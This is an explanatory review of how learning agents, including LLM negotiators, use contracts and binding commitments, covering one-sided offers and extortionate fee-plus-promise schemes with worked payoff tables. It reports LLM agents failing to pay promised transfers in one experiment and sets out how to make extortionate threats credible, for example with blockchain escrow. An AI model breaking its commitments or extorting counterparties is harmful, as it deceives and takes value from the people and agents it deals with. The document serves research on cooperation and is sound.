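# How learning agents exploit contracts and commitment mechanisms

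## How contracts between learning agents work, and what counts as exploiting them

In a multi-agent learning system, several computer programs act in the same environment, and each adjusts its behaviour over time to raise its own reward. Examples include automated bidders in online advertising auctions and agents that run on large language models (LLMs) and bargain for their users. Such agents often face a social dilemma, a situation in which the choice that is best for each agent separately is bad for all of them together. One remedy, which computer scientists borrowed from economics and law, is to let the agents sign contracts before they play. A contract here is a binding rule that moves reward between agents depending on what happens in the game. Contracts are one kind of commitment, which is a binding restriction on an agent's own future actions or payments that others can see and rely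 on.

Contracts can make every agent better off, but they also give an agent new ways to take reward from others. Telling these two uses apart requires understanding how the contracts work.

The standard example of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, in the usual version the defector receives 0 and the cooperator receives −3. Defecting is a dominant action because it gives an agent 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Two agents that follow this reasoning each receive −2, although they would each have received −1 if both had cooperated.

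LLM agents mostly defect, much as the theory predicts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. The five models from 2025 almost always defected. GPT-4o, which is older, cooperated about half the time, but it mostly defected in the game where players contribute to a common pot.

### The contract mechanism

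Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell set out the mechanism on which much of the later work builds in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022). They place a negotiation stage in front of the game. One agent, the proposer, picks a contract from a set of permitted contracts. The other agents, the responders, accept or refuse, and a single refusal sends everyone back to the original game. If all accept, the contract changes the rewards for the rest of play. For every state *s* of the environment and every combination of actions *a*, it gives each agent *i* a transfer θᵢ(*s*, *a*), so that the agent's new reward is

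rᵢ(*s*, *a*) + θᵢ(*s*, *a*), with Σᵢ θᵢ(*s*, *a*) = 0.

Because the transfers sum to zero, the contract creates no reward and destroys none.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the contract is that any agent that defects pays the other 1.5.

| Actions of A and B | Rewards without a contract | Rewards with the 1.5 fine |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| A cooperates, B defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
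| A defects, B cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Against a cooperator, an agent now gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting, since two fines of the same size cancel out. Cooperation is now the dominant action, by 0.5 in both cases. Any fine above 1 would make it dominant, because defecting gained an agent 1 in the original game. When both agents cooperate, neither pays the fine.

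Under this contract an agent can still defect, but it cannot then withhold the 1.5 transfer, which is deducted from its reward automatically. Breach of contract is therefore impossible in the model.

That is a strong assumption, and an experiment in which payments were only promised suggests how much depends on it. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of LLM agents cross a board of coloured tiles, paying for each step with a chip of the tile's colour. Each agent held chips of mostly one colour, so it often needed the other's help. When the agents could only promise to pay for each other's tiles, they failed to deliver on 32% of the promised payments on average across six models. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some failures were deliberate, while in others the agent had run out of chips.

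The model also assumes that agents can transfer reward to each other without loss. Tewolde and colleagues note that this is often untrue. For example, giving away an object of sentimental value does not transfer that value to the recipient. When reward can be transferred without loss, contracts can produce payoffs that do not exist in the original game. In one of their examples, the first player can earn 1 by playing safe or 0 by doing something that may be worth 10 to the second player. Without a contract, the first player plays safe and the second gets nothing. If the second player commits to transferring 5 in return for the helpful action, both end up with 5.

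### What rational players do, and what learners do

Whether a responder should accept a contract depends on its fallback payoff, which is what it expects to get without the contract. In the prisoner's dilemma the fallback is −2, because without a contract both agents defect. The contract with the fine is worth −1, so accepting it gains the responder 1. In richer settings the fallback is harder to determine. For example, the agents on the coloured board could still trade chips after contract talks failed, so an agent's fallback depended on how much trading it expected.

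The usual prediction for rational players in a game with several stages is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating at any point of the game, including points that play never reaches. The last condition rules out empty threats. Suppose the responder announces that it will refuse any contract worth less than −0.5 to it. If the proposer believed this, it would have reason to offer more. But if the proposer offers a contract worth −1, refusing would leave the responder 1 worse off than accepting, so a rational responder accepts. The proposer therefore has no reason to believe the announcement unless the responder can bind itself to it.

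Christoffersen and colleagues use this concept to prove a welfare theorem for all fully observable Markov games, in which the agents' actions affect how the state changes and every agent sees the current state. If the set of permitted contracts is rich enough and one agent makes the proposal, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts yields the highest total reward that the agents could reach together. In the prisoner's dilemma, that total is −2 instead of −4. The journal version by Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, adds that a richer set of contracts also leads to higher welfare when agents see only part of the state.

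The guarantee depends on the details of the negotiation. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues tested, every agent drafts a contract, the agents vote on the drafts, and each then accepts or rejects the winning draft. Cooperation is still an equilibrium, but so is all agents rejecting the contract and defecting, because an agent that expects another to reject it loses nothing by rejecting it too.

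The veto matters even more. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that the prisoner's dilemma stays unsolved if players can commit to side payments (transfers between players that depend on the actions taken in the game) without anyone's consent. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, attribute the problem to the freedom such payments give each player to reshape the game, with no safeguard against misuse of the commitment stage itself. They consider the natural fix, a vote to cancel all commitments before play, unrealistic in most settings because players would need the power to void other people's binding contracts. Requiring a veto therefore limits where the welfare theorem applies. On a blockchain, for example, anyone can, without asking the recipient, lock up money in a program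 that pays out under fixed conditions.

All of this concerns players who reason their way to an equilibrium, whereas learning agents proceed by trial and error. The most common idealisation of them is the no-regret learner, which in the long run does at least as well, on average, as its best single fixed action would have done. Over *T* rounds, an agent's regret is

max over *a* of Σₜ uᵢ(*a*, others' actions in round *t*) − Σₜ uᵢ(actual actions in round *t*),

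and the agent has no regret if this quantity, divided by *T*, goes to zero or below as *T* grows. The benchmark holds the other agents' past behaviour fixed, and so it ignores how they might have responded to a different choice. That is why no-regret learning does not by itself produce cooperation. As Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, point out, no-regret agents in the prisoner's dilemma learn to defect.

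Multiplicative weights, the best-known no-regret algorithm, shows how a contract changes what an agent learns. The agent starts with equal weights for all actions and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. After every round it multiplies each weight by 1 + η*m*, where *m* is the payoff the action would have brought and η is a small learning rate. If η = 0.1 and the partner always defects, then in the original game cooperating (−3) multiplies its weight by 0.7 and defecting (−2) by 0.8, and the probability of cooperating drops from 50% to about 6% after 20 rounds. With the 1.5 fine in force, the factors are 0.85 and 0.8, and the probability of cooperating rises to about 77% after 20 rounds.

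Multiplicative weights is also a mean-based algorithm, meaning it rarely plays actions whose total past payoff is clearly below the best. Relying on past totals makes a learner predictable. A no-swap-regret learner meets a stricter standard. In hindsight, it could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another.

A learner that plays well once a contract is in force may still negotiate badly. Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues (2023), in *Game Manipulators*, simulated regret-minimising agents in games altered by binding offers. The agents avoided dominated actions but, depending on the game, did not always converge to the subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the welfare theorem cannot yet be used to predict what learners will do.

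In experiments with LLM agents by Tewolde and colleagues, average payoffs with contracts were 80% of the way from the universal defection level to the universal cooperation level. The figure was 7% with no mechanism and 59% when the same players met repeatedly.

### Four comparisons

A high average payoff can hide an unequal division. On a scale where 0 is an agent's payoff when everyone defects and 1 is its payoff when everyone cooperates, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts in these experiments, more than it would have earned from universal cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, with a wide margin of error, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". These averages are not enough to determine whether other agents exploited Claude, because "exploited" covers several different complaints, each based on a different comparison.

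The responder's gain from a contract is its payoff under the contract minus its payoff from refusing. A rational responder never accepts a loss, so exploitation depends on how its gain compares with the proposer's. A one-sided offer leaves the responder no worse off than refusing would, but gives the proposer nearly all the gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fine of 1.5 brings a total gain of 2, which the agents share equally. If the contract also makes the responder pay the proposer a flat fee of 0.9, the proposer gains 1.9 and the responder 0.1. A responder that is still learning may even accept a loss, because it has not yet found out what payoff it would get by refusing.

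The right comparison for an offer is with no offer at all, rather than with refusal, because the proposer may have changed what happens if the responder refuses. An offer is extortionate if the responder accepts it only because the proposer has committed to making refusal worse for the responder than having had no offer. In the main example of Ramírez and colleagues, a player who would have earned 10 without an offer pays a fee and keeps 7, because refusing would leave him with 6. Accepting leaves him with 1 more than refusing, but 3 less than if he had received no offer.

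Both comparisons cover only the parties to the contract. A third party is someone affected by a contract who neither signs it nor can veto it, and harm to third parties is measured by comparing their payoffs with and without the contract. Kolumbus and colleagues analyse auctions in which the bidders' learning agents may pay one another. In second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the bidders can collude fully and gain at the expense of the seller, a third party who is left with almost no revenue. By contrast, they prove that in games with only two players, such payments leave neither player worse off than in a game without payments.

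The behaviour a contract pays for can differ from the behaviour its parties wanted, because a contract can depend only on what the system records, which may be a poor measure of the agreement's purpose. A loophole is behaviour that meets the written conditions while defeating that purpose. For example, if a downstream agent pays an upstream agent 1 for every unit of waste it removes from a river, the upstream agent can repeatedly tip waste in, take it out and collect the payment without making the river any cleaner.

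The same contract can fail on several of these counts. The payoff comparisons also need a counterfactual, meaning what the parties would have earned without the offer. A researcher can easily get this in a simulation by running the game again without the offer. Outside a simulation, someone has to estimate it, and the parties have strong reasons to disagree about the estimate.

### A hard bargain and a justified penalty

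The first difficult case for these definitions is a hard bargain that still benefits both sides. The contract with the 0.9 fee leaves the responder with −1.9, compared with −2 if it had refused the offer or never received one. The offer is therefore one-sided but not extortionate. The responder may object to the division, but the proposer has not harmed it. What share counts as "nearly all" is a matter of degree, and no theorem sets the cut-off.

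In the coloured-tile game, harsh terms do not always make a deal one-sided. Players score only if they reach the goal, which earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over. On 40 of the boards, one player, Red, can finish alone, while the other, Blue, needs at least one of Red's chips. Without a trade, Red gets 70 points and Blue gets 0. In one type of contract, Wyse and colleagues let each player promise the other up to 20 of its points, to be transferred on reaching the goal. On 39% of these unequal boards, the agents agreed that only one side would receive anything. Red's take-it-or-leave-it offers were associated with an average net gain for Red of 7.4 points in the negotiated terms.

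Blue still gets most of the gains from such a deal, even though it sounds like exploitation. Suppose Blue needs one chip and signs away the full 20 points. Red ends with 85 and Blue with 55, so Blue keeps 55 of the 70 points that the deal created. The cap on transfers protects Blue, and without it the same bargaining position could have produced a very different split. When a program enforced contracts over which tiles to cover, instead of over points, Blue's average score was 68% higher than without a contract, while Red's did not change significantly. The six models, all released in 2025, played only against copies of themselves. A stronger negotiator might take a larger share when facing a weaker one.

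A penalty can leave a defector worse off without making the contract coercive. With the 1.5 fine, a lone defector gets −1.5 instead of the 0 it would get without the contract. But the relevant comparison is between what an agent can expect with the agreement as a whole, which is −1, and without it, which is −2. The fine also applies only to agents that accepted it, whereas extortion penalizes agents for refusing. Social norms and coercion both depend on the power to punish, so *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, lists sanctioning among the dual-use capabilities.

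But some penalties for refusal look legitimate. Ramírez and colleagues describe a market for a harmful good, such as cars that run on fossil fuel. An outsider tells a producer to pay a fee, or else the outsider will subsidise low production, which would shift the market against the producer. The researchers call this extortion if the outsider is a dominant firm, but if it is a government, they call the fee a tax and the arrangement regulation. The producer's payoffs can be identical in the two cases, so both offers count as extortionate when compared with a world without the offer, and any defence of the government has to rest on the effect on everyone else. That defence is weaker than it looks in this example, because the producer's rational reply is to pay. The market then carries on as before and output of the harmful good stays high, so the public gains only if the government spends the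 money well.

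## One-sided offers: why the proposer can take the whole gain

A rational proposer in the prisoner's dilemma would charge a fee of 1 rather than 0.9, leaving the responder with no gain. The proof of the welfare theorem shows why. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), the conference version of their paper on contracts, gives the full proof and points out that only the proposer benefits.

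### How the proof works

Let W* be the highest total reward that the agents can reach together, and let Fⱼ be the fallback payoff of responder *j*. Because transfers sum to zero, no contract can raise the total above W*. Any responder that would get less than its fallback payoff vetoes the contract. The proposer can therefore keep at most

W* − Σⱼ Fⱼ,

which is the best total minus what it must leave to the responders.

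A contract with two parts reaches this limit. One part fines any agent that departs from the plan that produces W*. The fine is Rₘₐₓ/(1 − γ), where Rₘₐₓ is the largest reward available in a single step and γ is the factor, below 1, by which agents discount each further step. An agent that earned Rₘₐₓ in every step forever would collect exactly this much. (Where rewards can be negative, the fine may have to be up to twice as large, but the argument stays the same.)

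The other part is a signing payment, which each responder makes when it accepts. If the plan gives responder *j* a payoff of Pⱼ, its signing payment is Pⱼ − Fⱼ, so it ends up with exactly Fⱼ. The proposer gets its own payoff from the plan, P₁, plus all the signing payments:

P₁ + Σⱼ (Pⱼ − Fⱼ) = W* − Σⱼ Fⱼ.

If a responder would do worse under the plan than by refusing, its signing payment is negative, meaning the proposer pays that responder just enough to make it agree.

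A responder that gains nothing is indifferent between accepting and refusing, so the proof has to rule out refusal. Suppose the responders refused. The proposer could then divide a small amount ε among them, and they would all strictly prefer to accept. But any smaller positive amount would also be enough and would leave the proposer with more, so the proposer would have no best offer. Every player in an equilibrium must be making a best choice, so in any equilibrium the responders accept an offer that gives them nothing.

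The contract must also be efficient. If it produced less than W*, the proposer could not get this much without pushing some responder below its fallback payoff, and that responder would refuse. In this proof, the responders' payoffs are fixed, so any increase in the total goes to the proposer. This explains both the one-sided split and the efficient outcome, since a selfish proposer gains most by choosing the plan that is best for the group.

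In the prisoner's dilemma, the best total is −2 and the responder's fallback is −2, so the proposer can get at most −2 − (−2) = 0. The table shows signing payments of different sizes, each combined with the earlier fine of 1.5 for defection, which makes both agents cooperate.

| Signing payment | Proposer's payoff | Responder's payoff | Responder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | Accept |
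| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Accept |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | −1.9 | Accept |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | Accept, though indifferent |
| 1.1 | −2 | −2 | Refuse |

With a signing payment of 1, the proposer gets the same payoff as a lone defector would in the original game, even though both agents cooperate.

The split becomes more lopsided in larger groups. In Christoffersen and colleagues' *n*-agent version of the game, each agent gets *n* if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. With eight agents, the best total is 64. The proposer can collect 7 from each of the other seven agents, leaving them with 1 each and itself with 57.

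### What the result depends on

The proposer needs a way to collect its gain. If a contract in the prisoner's dilemma can only fine defectors, neither agent pays the other when both cooperate, so each gets −1. Banning only signing payments would not ensure this equal split, because the proposer could write the same charge into the rules of play, for example by making the responder pay 1 whatever either agent does. The split depends on the whole set of permitted contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting transfers for fairness, but warn that this may reduce welfare.

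The theorem also requires that only one agent makes proposals. Letting that agent propose repeatedly does not help the responders, because the same limit applies each time. Letting a second agent propose can change the split, but it can also make the efficiency result fail. Christoffersen and colleagues give an example based on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which agent 1 keeps the right to propose only while it cooperates and agent 2 defects. The equilibrium contract preserves this outcome, with a total payoff of −3 per round instead of the efficient −2. Agent 1 accepts the lower total because an efficient contract would give agent 2 the power to propose.

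Counteroffers weaken the proposer's position. *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) describes the standard case of two players dividing a pie. If there is only one round, the proposer holds all the power, but if there are two, the advantage passes to the other player, who makes the last offer. Suppose that each round of delay shrinks the pie to 0.9 of its size. In the second round, the other player could take everything that remained, which is 0.9 of the original pie, so the first proposer must offer that much immediately and keeps only 0.1.

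If there is no fixed last round, the split is nearly even. Let *x* be the proposer's share and δ the fraction of the pie that survives each round. A responder that refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and can expect a share *x* of the smaller pie, which is worth δ*x* now. The proposer has to offer at least that much, so 1 − *x* = δ*x*, and *x* = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the proposer keeps about 53%. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would gain 1.05 and the responder 0.95. Differences in patience matter far more. If a round of delay leaves the proposer with 90% of the value (δ = 0.9) and the responder with 40% (δ = 0.4), the proposer keeps about 94%.

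A proposer also needs to know the responder's fallback payoff. Suppose it thinks −2 and −1.4 are equally likely, because the responder may have another partner. If it asks for a signing payment of 1, only a responder with the worse fallback accepts, and the proposer averages −1. If it asks for 0.4, a responder with either fallback accepts, and the proposer gets −0.6. So it asks for 0.4, and a responder whose fallback is −2 gains 0.6. But if the proposer is 90% sure that the fallback is −2, it does better by asking for 1 and losing one deal in ten. Private information can therefore protect responders, but it can also prevent agreements that would benefit both sides.

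The last step of the proof relies on responders reacting to arbitrarily small gains, which learners do slowly. Suppose a responder learns whether to accept by multiplicative weights, with the same learning rate of 0.1 as before, and starts from even odds. If the signing payment is 1, accepting and refusing bring the same payoff, so it keeps accepting half the time. If the payment is 0.9, it accepts with a probability of about 56% after 20 rounds and 78% after 100. If the payment is 0.5, the probability reaches 77% after 20 rounds. After 20 rounds, the proposer's expected payoff per round is −0.84 with a payment of 0.5 and −0.93 with a payment of 0.9. A proposer that needs agreements soon should therefore be more generous than the theorem implies. This calculation covers only one simple algorithm, and real learners may behave differently.

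### What learning agents did

The contract experiments do not settle whether learners discover one-sided offers. Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in several games, but they reported only the total reward, not how it was divided between proposer and responders. Each type of contract had one adjustable number, such as the size of the fine, and none included a signing payment. In the prisoner's dilemma and in a game of contributions to a common fund, no transfers occur if everyone cooperates, so a contract that worked perfectly would have split the gain equally by design.

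In Emergency Merge, another of the paper's games, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars. It loses 100 for every step of delay, while each car loses 1. The ambulance can offer the cars a subsidy to stay behind it, and its best offer is the smallest subsidy that persuades them to give way. Contracts raised total reward well above what separately trained agents achieved. This game would have been more informative if the paper had reported how much of the gain the ambulance kept.

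Wyse and colleagues measure each side's score in the coloured-tile game, but their summary measures can miss a one-sided deal. One is the Gini coefficient, which for two players runs from 0 for equal scores to 0.5 when one player has everything. On the unequal boards, Blue scores nothing without a trade, so the coefficient is 0.5. If Red took the entire gain from a deal, the scores would be 140 and 0, and the coefficient would still be 0.5. Another measure is whether both players did better than they could have without interacting, and scores of 139 and 1 would meet that test. A researcher has to compare each player's gain over its own fallback payoff to detect a one-sided deal.

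The clearest evidence from learners comes from a simulated fruit market, which had no contracts in the strict sense. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Johanson, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind trained simulated apple farmers and banana farmers to grow, trade and eat fruit. In the basic version, each agent chose from 18 offers, such as two apples for one banana, and the environment matched compatible offers. Both groups made offers, the price settled at one banana per apple, and each farmer earned a reward of about 1,000 per episode.

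The researchers then added actions that let an agent accept the best offer nearby. Apple farmers stopped making offers and only accepted them. The average price of an apple fell to 0.83 bananas. Banana farmers now earned almost 1,500 per episode, and apple farmers just over 1,000. The new actions made trade more frequent and raised total reward, but banana farmers, who made the offers, got nearly all of the increase. The split in the welfare theorem is similar, but the theorem measures gains against refusing the offer, while here they are measured against the market without the new actions.

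To test whether this was a coincidence, Johanson and colleagues ran 14 simulations with different supplies of apples and bananas. In all 14, one group ended up making all the offers, and that group got a better price than in the matching simulation without accept actions. In 11 of the 12 simulations where one fruit was scarcer, its growers made the offers. But scarcity alone cannot explain the price shift, because the matching simulations had the same supplies. The researchers ran each simulation only once and caution that a repeat might settle on a slightly different price.

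Their explanation is that accepting is easier to learn than proposing. An agent that accepts only has to learn one of two actions, while an agent that proposes has to find a suitable offer among 18. Some agents learned to accept first, and the slower learners then adjusted their offers to exploit this. The welfare theorem assigns the role of proposer in advance, but here the role emerged from the difference in difficulty. Neither side had the advantage when both had to make offers.

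Competition among the farmers probably limited how far the price could move, a limit that is absent when a single proposer faces a single responder. In the market with equal supplies, every banana farmer alternated between offering one banana for two apples and offering two bananas for two apples. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the farmers used the first offer to get a better price and the second to undercut each other.

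Responders can also learn to resist. Chang trained deep reinforcement learning agents to bargain and found that they used empty threats to get fairer splits from some opponents that reacted to their behaviour. A rational opponent would ignore such threats, but a trained agent may follow a policy of refusing low offers even when refusing leaves it worse off, and an opponent that has learned to expect this has a reason to offer more.

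### First offers between language models

In experiments with LLM agents, the first offer has a strong advantage in some settings and almost none in others. The largest effect appeared in Microsoft's simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), where assistant agents buy meals or building work for customers from agents that represent businesses. The assistants chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, which spread its choices most widely, accepted the first proposal from contractors 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%.

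These figures measure an advantage over rival sellers, not a larger share of the gain from a deal, but the two could be connected. A customer with several offers can normally play sellers off against each other. A customer that takes the first acceptable offer gives up this protection and behaves like the responder to a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so a fast seller could raise its price almost to the customer's limit. The experiments did not test this, because the agents did not learn from earlier transactions.

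Direct evidence on prices is mixed. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that GPT and Gemini models bargaining over a camera agreed on a lower average price when the buyer made the first offer, which suggests that opening is an advantage. But in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), sellers nearly always did better than buyers, whichever side opened, partly because they were more willing to walk away. GLM 5.1 reached a deal in every feasible negotiation as a buyer, but in only 90.2% as a seller. The data do not show whether models have learned that sellers ask for high prices or whether the range of possible prices favoured sellers.

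The largest of these studies suggests that the order of offers matters little when both sides can make counteroffers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew whether demand was high or low, and the seller did not. The agents took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both sides' prompts stated how much each side would lose from delay. These stated levels of patience accounted for 90% of the variation that the experimental design produced in the split. Which side opened, the level of demand and the capability of the model together accounted for the other 10%.

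This fits the theory of alternating offers, in which patience matters much more than making the first offer. But a company can tell its agent to bargain as though delay did no harm, even if delay hurts the company. Liang and Xu therefore treat patience as a setting that the agent's owner can choose strategically. The split also depended on the model. When models negotiated against copies of themselves, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models and 70% for Alibaba's.

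The weaker models sometimes accepted contracts worth less than their fallback payoff. Refusing a contract brought a profit of zero, and agents had instructions to reject any loss. Yet 19.2% of negotiations between the least capable models ended in a contract that lost one party money, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and 0.0% for the most capable ones. The welfare theorem's limit on the proposer's payoff therefore does not hold for every LLM agent, and a proposer facing a weak responder may be able to take more than the whole gain.

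### Is a one-sided offer exploitation?

One argument for tolerating one-sided offers is that the responder can veto them, which protects it from harm as long as the proposer has not made refusal worse. Another is that a proposer that expects to keep the gain has a reason to find the most productive contract, so forcing it to share could reduce the agents' total output.

In some systems, how the gain is divided hardly matters. Christoffersen and colleagues give the example of a fleet of robots that have to coordinate their locations. If one company owns all the robots, their separate rewards are a tool for training them, so it makes little difference which robot's reward is higher. In other systems, an unequal division may be justified. Few people would object if the ambulance in Emergency Merge kept most of the gain, since it needs the road far more than the cars do.

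But Christoffersen and colleagues call the result "clearly unfair" in other settings, and the prisoner's dilemma shows why. Both agents contribute equally by cooperating, yet the proposer ends with 0 and the responder with −2. If the responder had made the offer, the payoffs would be reversed. The proposer gets more only because it has the right to propose, which may be arbitrary. In the fruit market, agents became proposers because they were slower to learn how to accept offers.

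The objection is stronger when the agents act for different people. Wyse and colleagues argue that an agent acting on someone's behalf must put that person's interests first. An agent that accepts every offer worth at least its fallback payoff follows the logic of the welfare theorem, but its user may never gain from the contracts it signs.

A contract can leave the responder no worse off and still divide the gain unfairly. Chang mentions a common standard for fairness, the Nash solution, which picks the outcome with the highest product of the players' utilities. In the prisoner's dilemma, with utility measured as the gain over the fallback payoff, an equal split scores 1 × 1 = 1, and the contract with the 0.9 fee scores 1.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A contract with a signing payment of 1 scores 2 × 0 = 0, the same as no agreement, even though it produces the best possible total.

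## Extortionate offers: charging others for leaving the game alone

Even the most one-sided offer leaves a rational responder with its fallback payoff. An extortionate proposer gets around this limit by charging a fee to leave the game alone and committing to change the game for the worse if the responder refuses.

A proposer can extort others without threatening damage. Bono and Wolpert (2024) observe in *Game Mining* that a player's commitment to pay another player may help the payer and hurt the recipient. Ramírez and colleagues build a model of extortion on this idea.

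### How a promise of money becomes a threat

The base game has two players, Row (he) and Column (she). Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left or Right. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Base game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 14 | 9, 13 |
| Bottom | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

Row earns 1 more from Bottom than from Top whatever Column does, so he plays Bottom. Column's best reply is Right, which gives her 10 instead of 6. Row also gets 10. Column would prefer Row to play Top, since she would then get at least 13.

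Before the game, Column makes a binding offer to Row. Row can either pay Column a fee of 3 or have Column pay Row 2 whenever Row plays Top. If Row pays the fee, Row's payoff falls by 3 and Column's rises by 3 in every cell.

| Row pays the fee | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 17 | 6, 16 |
| Bottom | 2, 9 | 7, 13 |

A flat fee does not affect which action is best, so the players still choose Bottom and Right. Row gets 7 and Column gets 13.

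If Row refuses, the promise takes effect and 2 moves from Column to Row whenever he plays Top.

| Row refuses | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 12 | 11, 11 |
| Bottom | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

Top now gives Row a payoff 1 higher than Bottom does, whatever Column plays. Column knows this, so she plays Left, her best reply to Top. She gets 12 instead of 11, and Row ends with 6.

The promise hurts Row because he cannot commit to turning down the 2. If Column believed that he would turn it down and play Bottom, she would play Right, and he would get 10. But Top gives him more whichever column she chooses, so she has no reason to believe him.

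A rational Row therefore pays, because he gets 7 if he pays and 6 if he refuses. This is the subgame-perfect equilibrium of the whole game. Column benefits even if Row refuses, because she then gets 12 instead of 10.

### The largest fee

Let *f* be the fee and *p* the promised payment. Write R(T,L) for Row's payoff when he plays Top and Column plays Left, C(T,L) for Column's payoff in the same cell, and so on. Ramírez and colleagues give four conditions for the threat to work:

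- R(T,R) + *p* > R(B,R) > R(T,R). When Column plays Right, Row originally prefers Bottom, and the promise makes him prefer Top.
- R(T,L) + *p* ≥ R(B,L). Row still plays Top after Column switches to Left.
- C(T,L) > C(T,R). Column's best reply to Top is Left.
- R(B,R) − *f* > R(T,L) + *p*. Row does better by paying than by refusing.

In the base game, the first condition requires a promise of more than 1, which also satisfies the second. The last condition becomes 10 − *f* > 4 + *p*, so the fee must be less than 6 − *p*.

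| Promise | Row's payoff if he refuses | Row pays any fee below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | No fee |
| 1.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | No fee |

A promise of just over 1 therefore supports a demand of nearly 5, half of what Row would have earned without the offer. Promising more would weaken the threat, because Row collects the promised money if he refuses.

A promise can also be too small. Ramírez and colleagues say any positive promise is enough as long as Row is better off accepting, but this conflicts with their first condition. With a promise of 0.5, Row still prefers Bottom, so refusing leaves him with 10 and he has no reason to pay.

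In general, the same conditions imply that, with the smallest promise that works, the fee can approach but not exceed the smaller of R(T,R) − R(T,L) and R(B,R) − R(B,L). These are the amounts Row loses when Column switches from Right to Left, and both are 5 here. The largest fee therefore depends on how much Column's choice matters to Row, not on how much money the proposer has, as long as the proposer can fund the small promise.

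The threat also works only if Column's best action depends on Row's. If Right were her best action whatever Row did, Row could refuse, play Top and collect 11, and the promise would be a gift. Similarly, Bono and Wolpert find that a contract between a player and an outsider cannot profit both of them if the other player has a strictly dominant action.

Column could also use a promise without demanding a fee. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who commits to her own action and to payments that depend on the outcome. Unlike the contracts in the welfare theorem, these commitments do not need anyone's consent. To make the other player choose a particular action, the leader has to pay him the difference between his payoff from that action and his payoff from his best alternative.

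In the base game, Column has to pay 1 to Row to make him choose Top. If she commits to Left, she ends with 13 and he ends with 5. If she commits to Right, she ends with 12. Her best commitment without a fee is therefore worth 13, while extortion can bring her nearly 15. Row ends with about 5 in both cases. Column gains the extra 2 because Bottom and Right produce a total of 20, compared with 18 for Top and Left.

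Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a computer can find the leader's best commitment efficiently in any two-player game. With two or more followers who choose simultaneously, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Computational difficulty therefore offers little protection against extortionate offers in two-player games, at least when the payoffs are known.

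### When an outsider makes the offer

Someone who has no part in the game can make Row the same offer.

| | Row | Column | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Row pays 3 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Row refuses | 6 | 14 | −2 |

Row faces the same choice as before, so he should pay. But the outsider takes a risk that Column did not, because he loses 2 if Row refuses. With these amounts, the outsider profits on average only if Row accepts more than 40% of the time. With a promise of 1.1 and a fee of 4.8, an acceptance rate of 19% would be enough.

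The outsider must also be unable to withdraw the promise. After a refusal, cancelling it would save the outsider 2 and raise Row's payoff from 6 to 10, so both would want to cancel. If Row expected this, he would refuse to pay the fee. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that the outsider could deposit the 2 with a notary, who returns it if Row pays and otherwise holds it for Row. A program on a blockchain can replace the notary, which the researchers warn could make such schemes more common.

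A promise of money is also less open to renegotiation than a threat of violence. Violence usually harms the person who carries it out too, so after the game both sides may prefer to settle on something else. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2002) points out that a payment only moves money from one player to another. Once it is due, no alternative is better for both sides.

A player cannot use an offer that lapses on refusal to extort another player. *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (Goranko and Turrini, 2013) analyses offers in which one player promises a payment in return for a matching promise. If the other player rejects the offer, neither owes anything and the game stays as it was, so refusing is no worse than never having received the offer.

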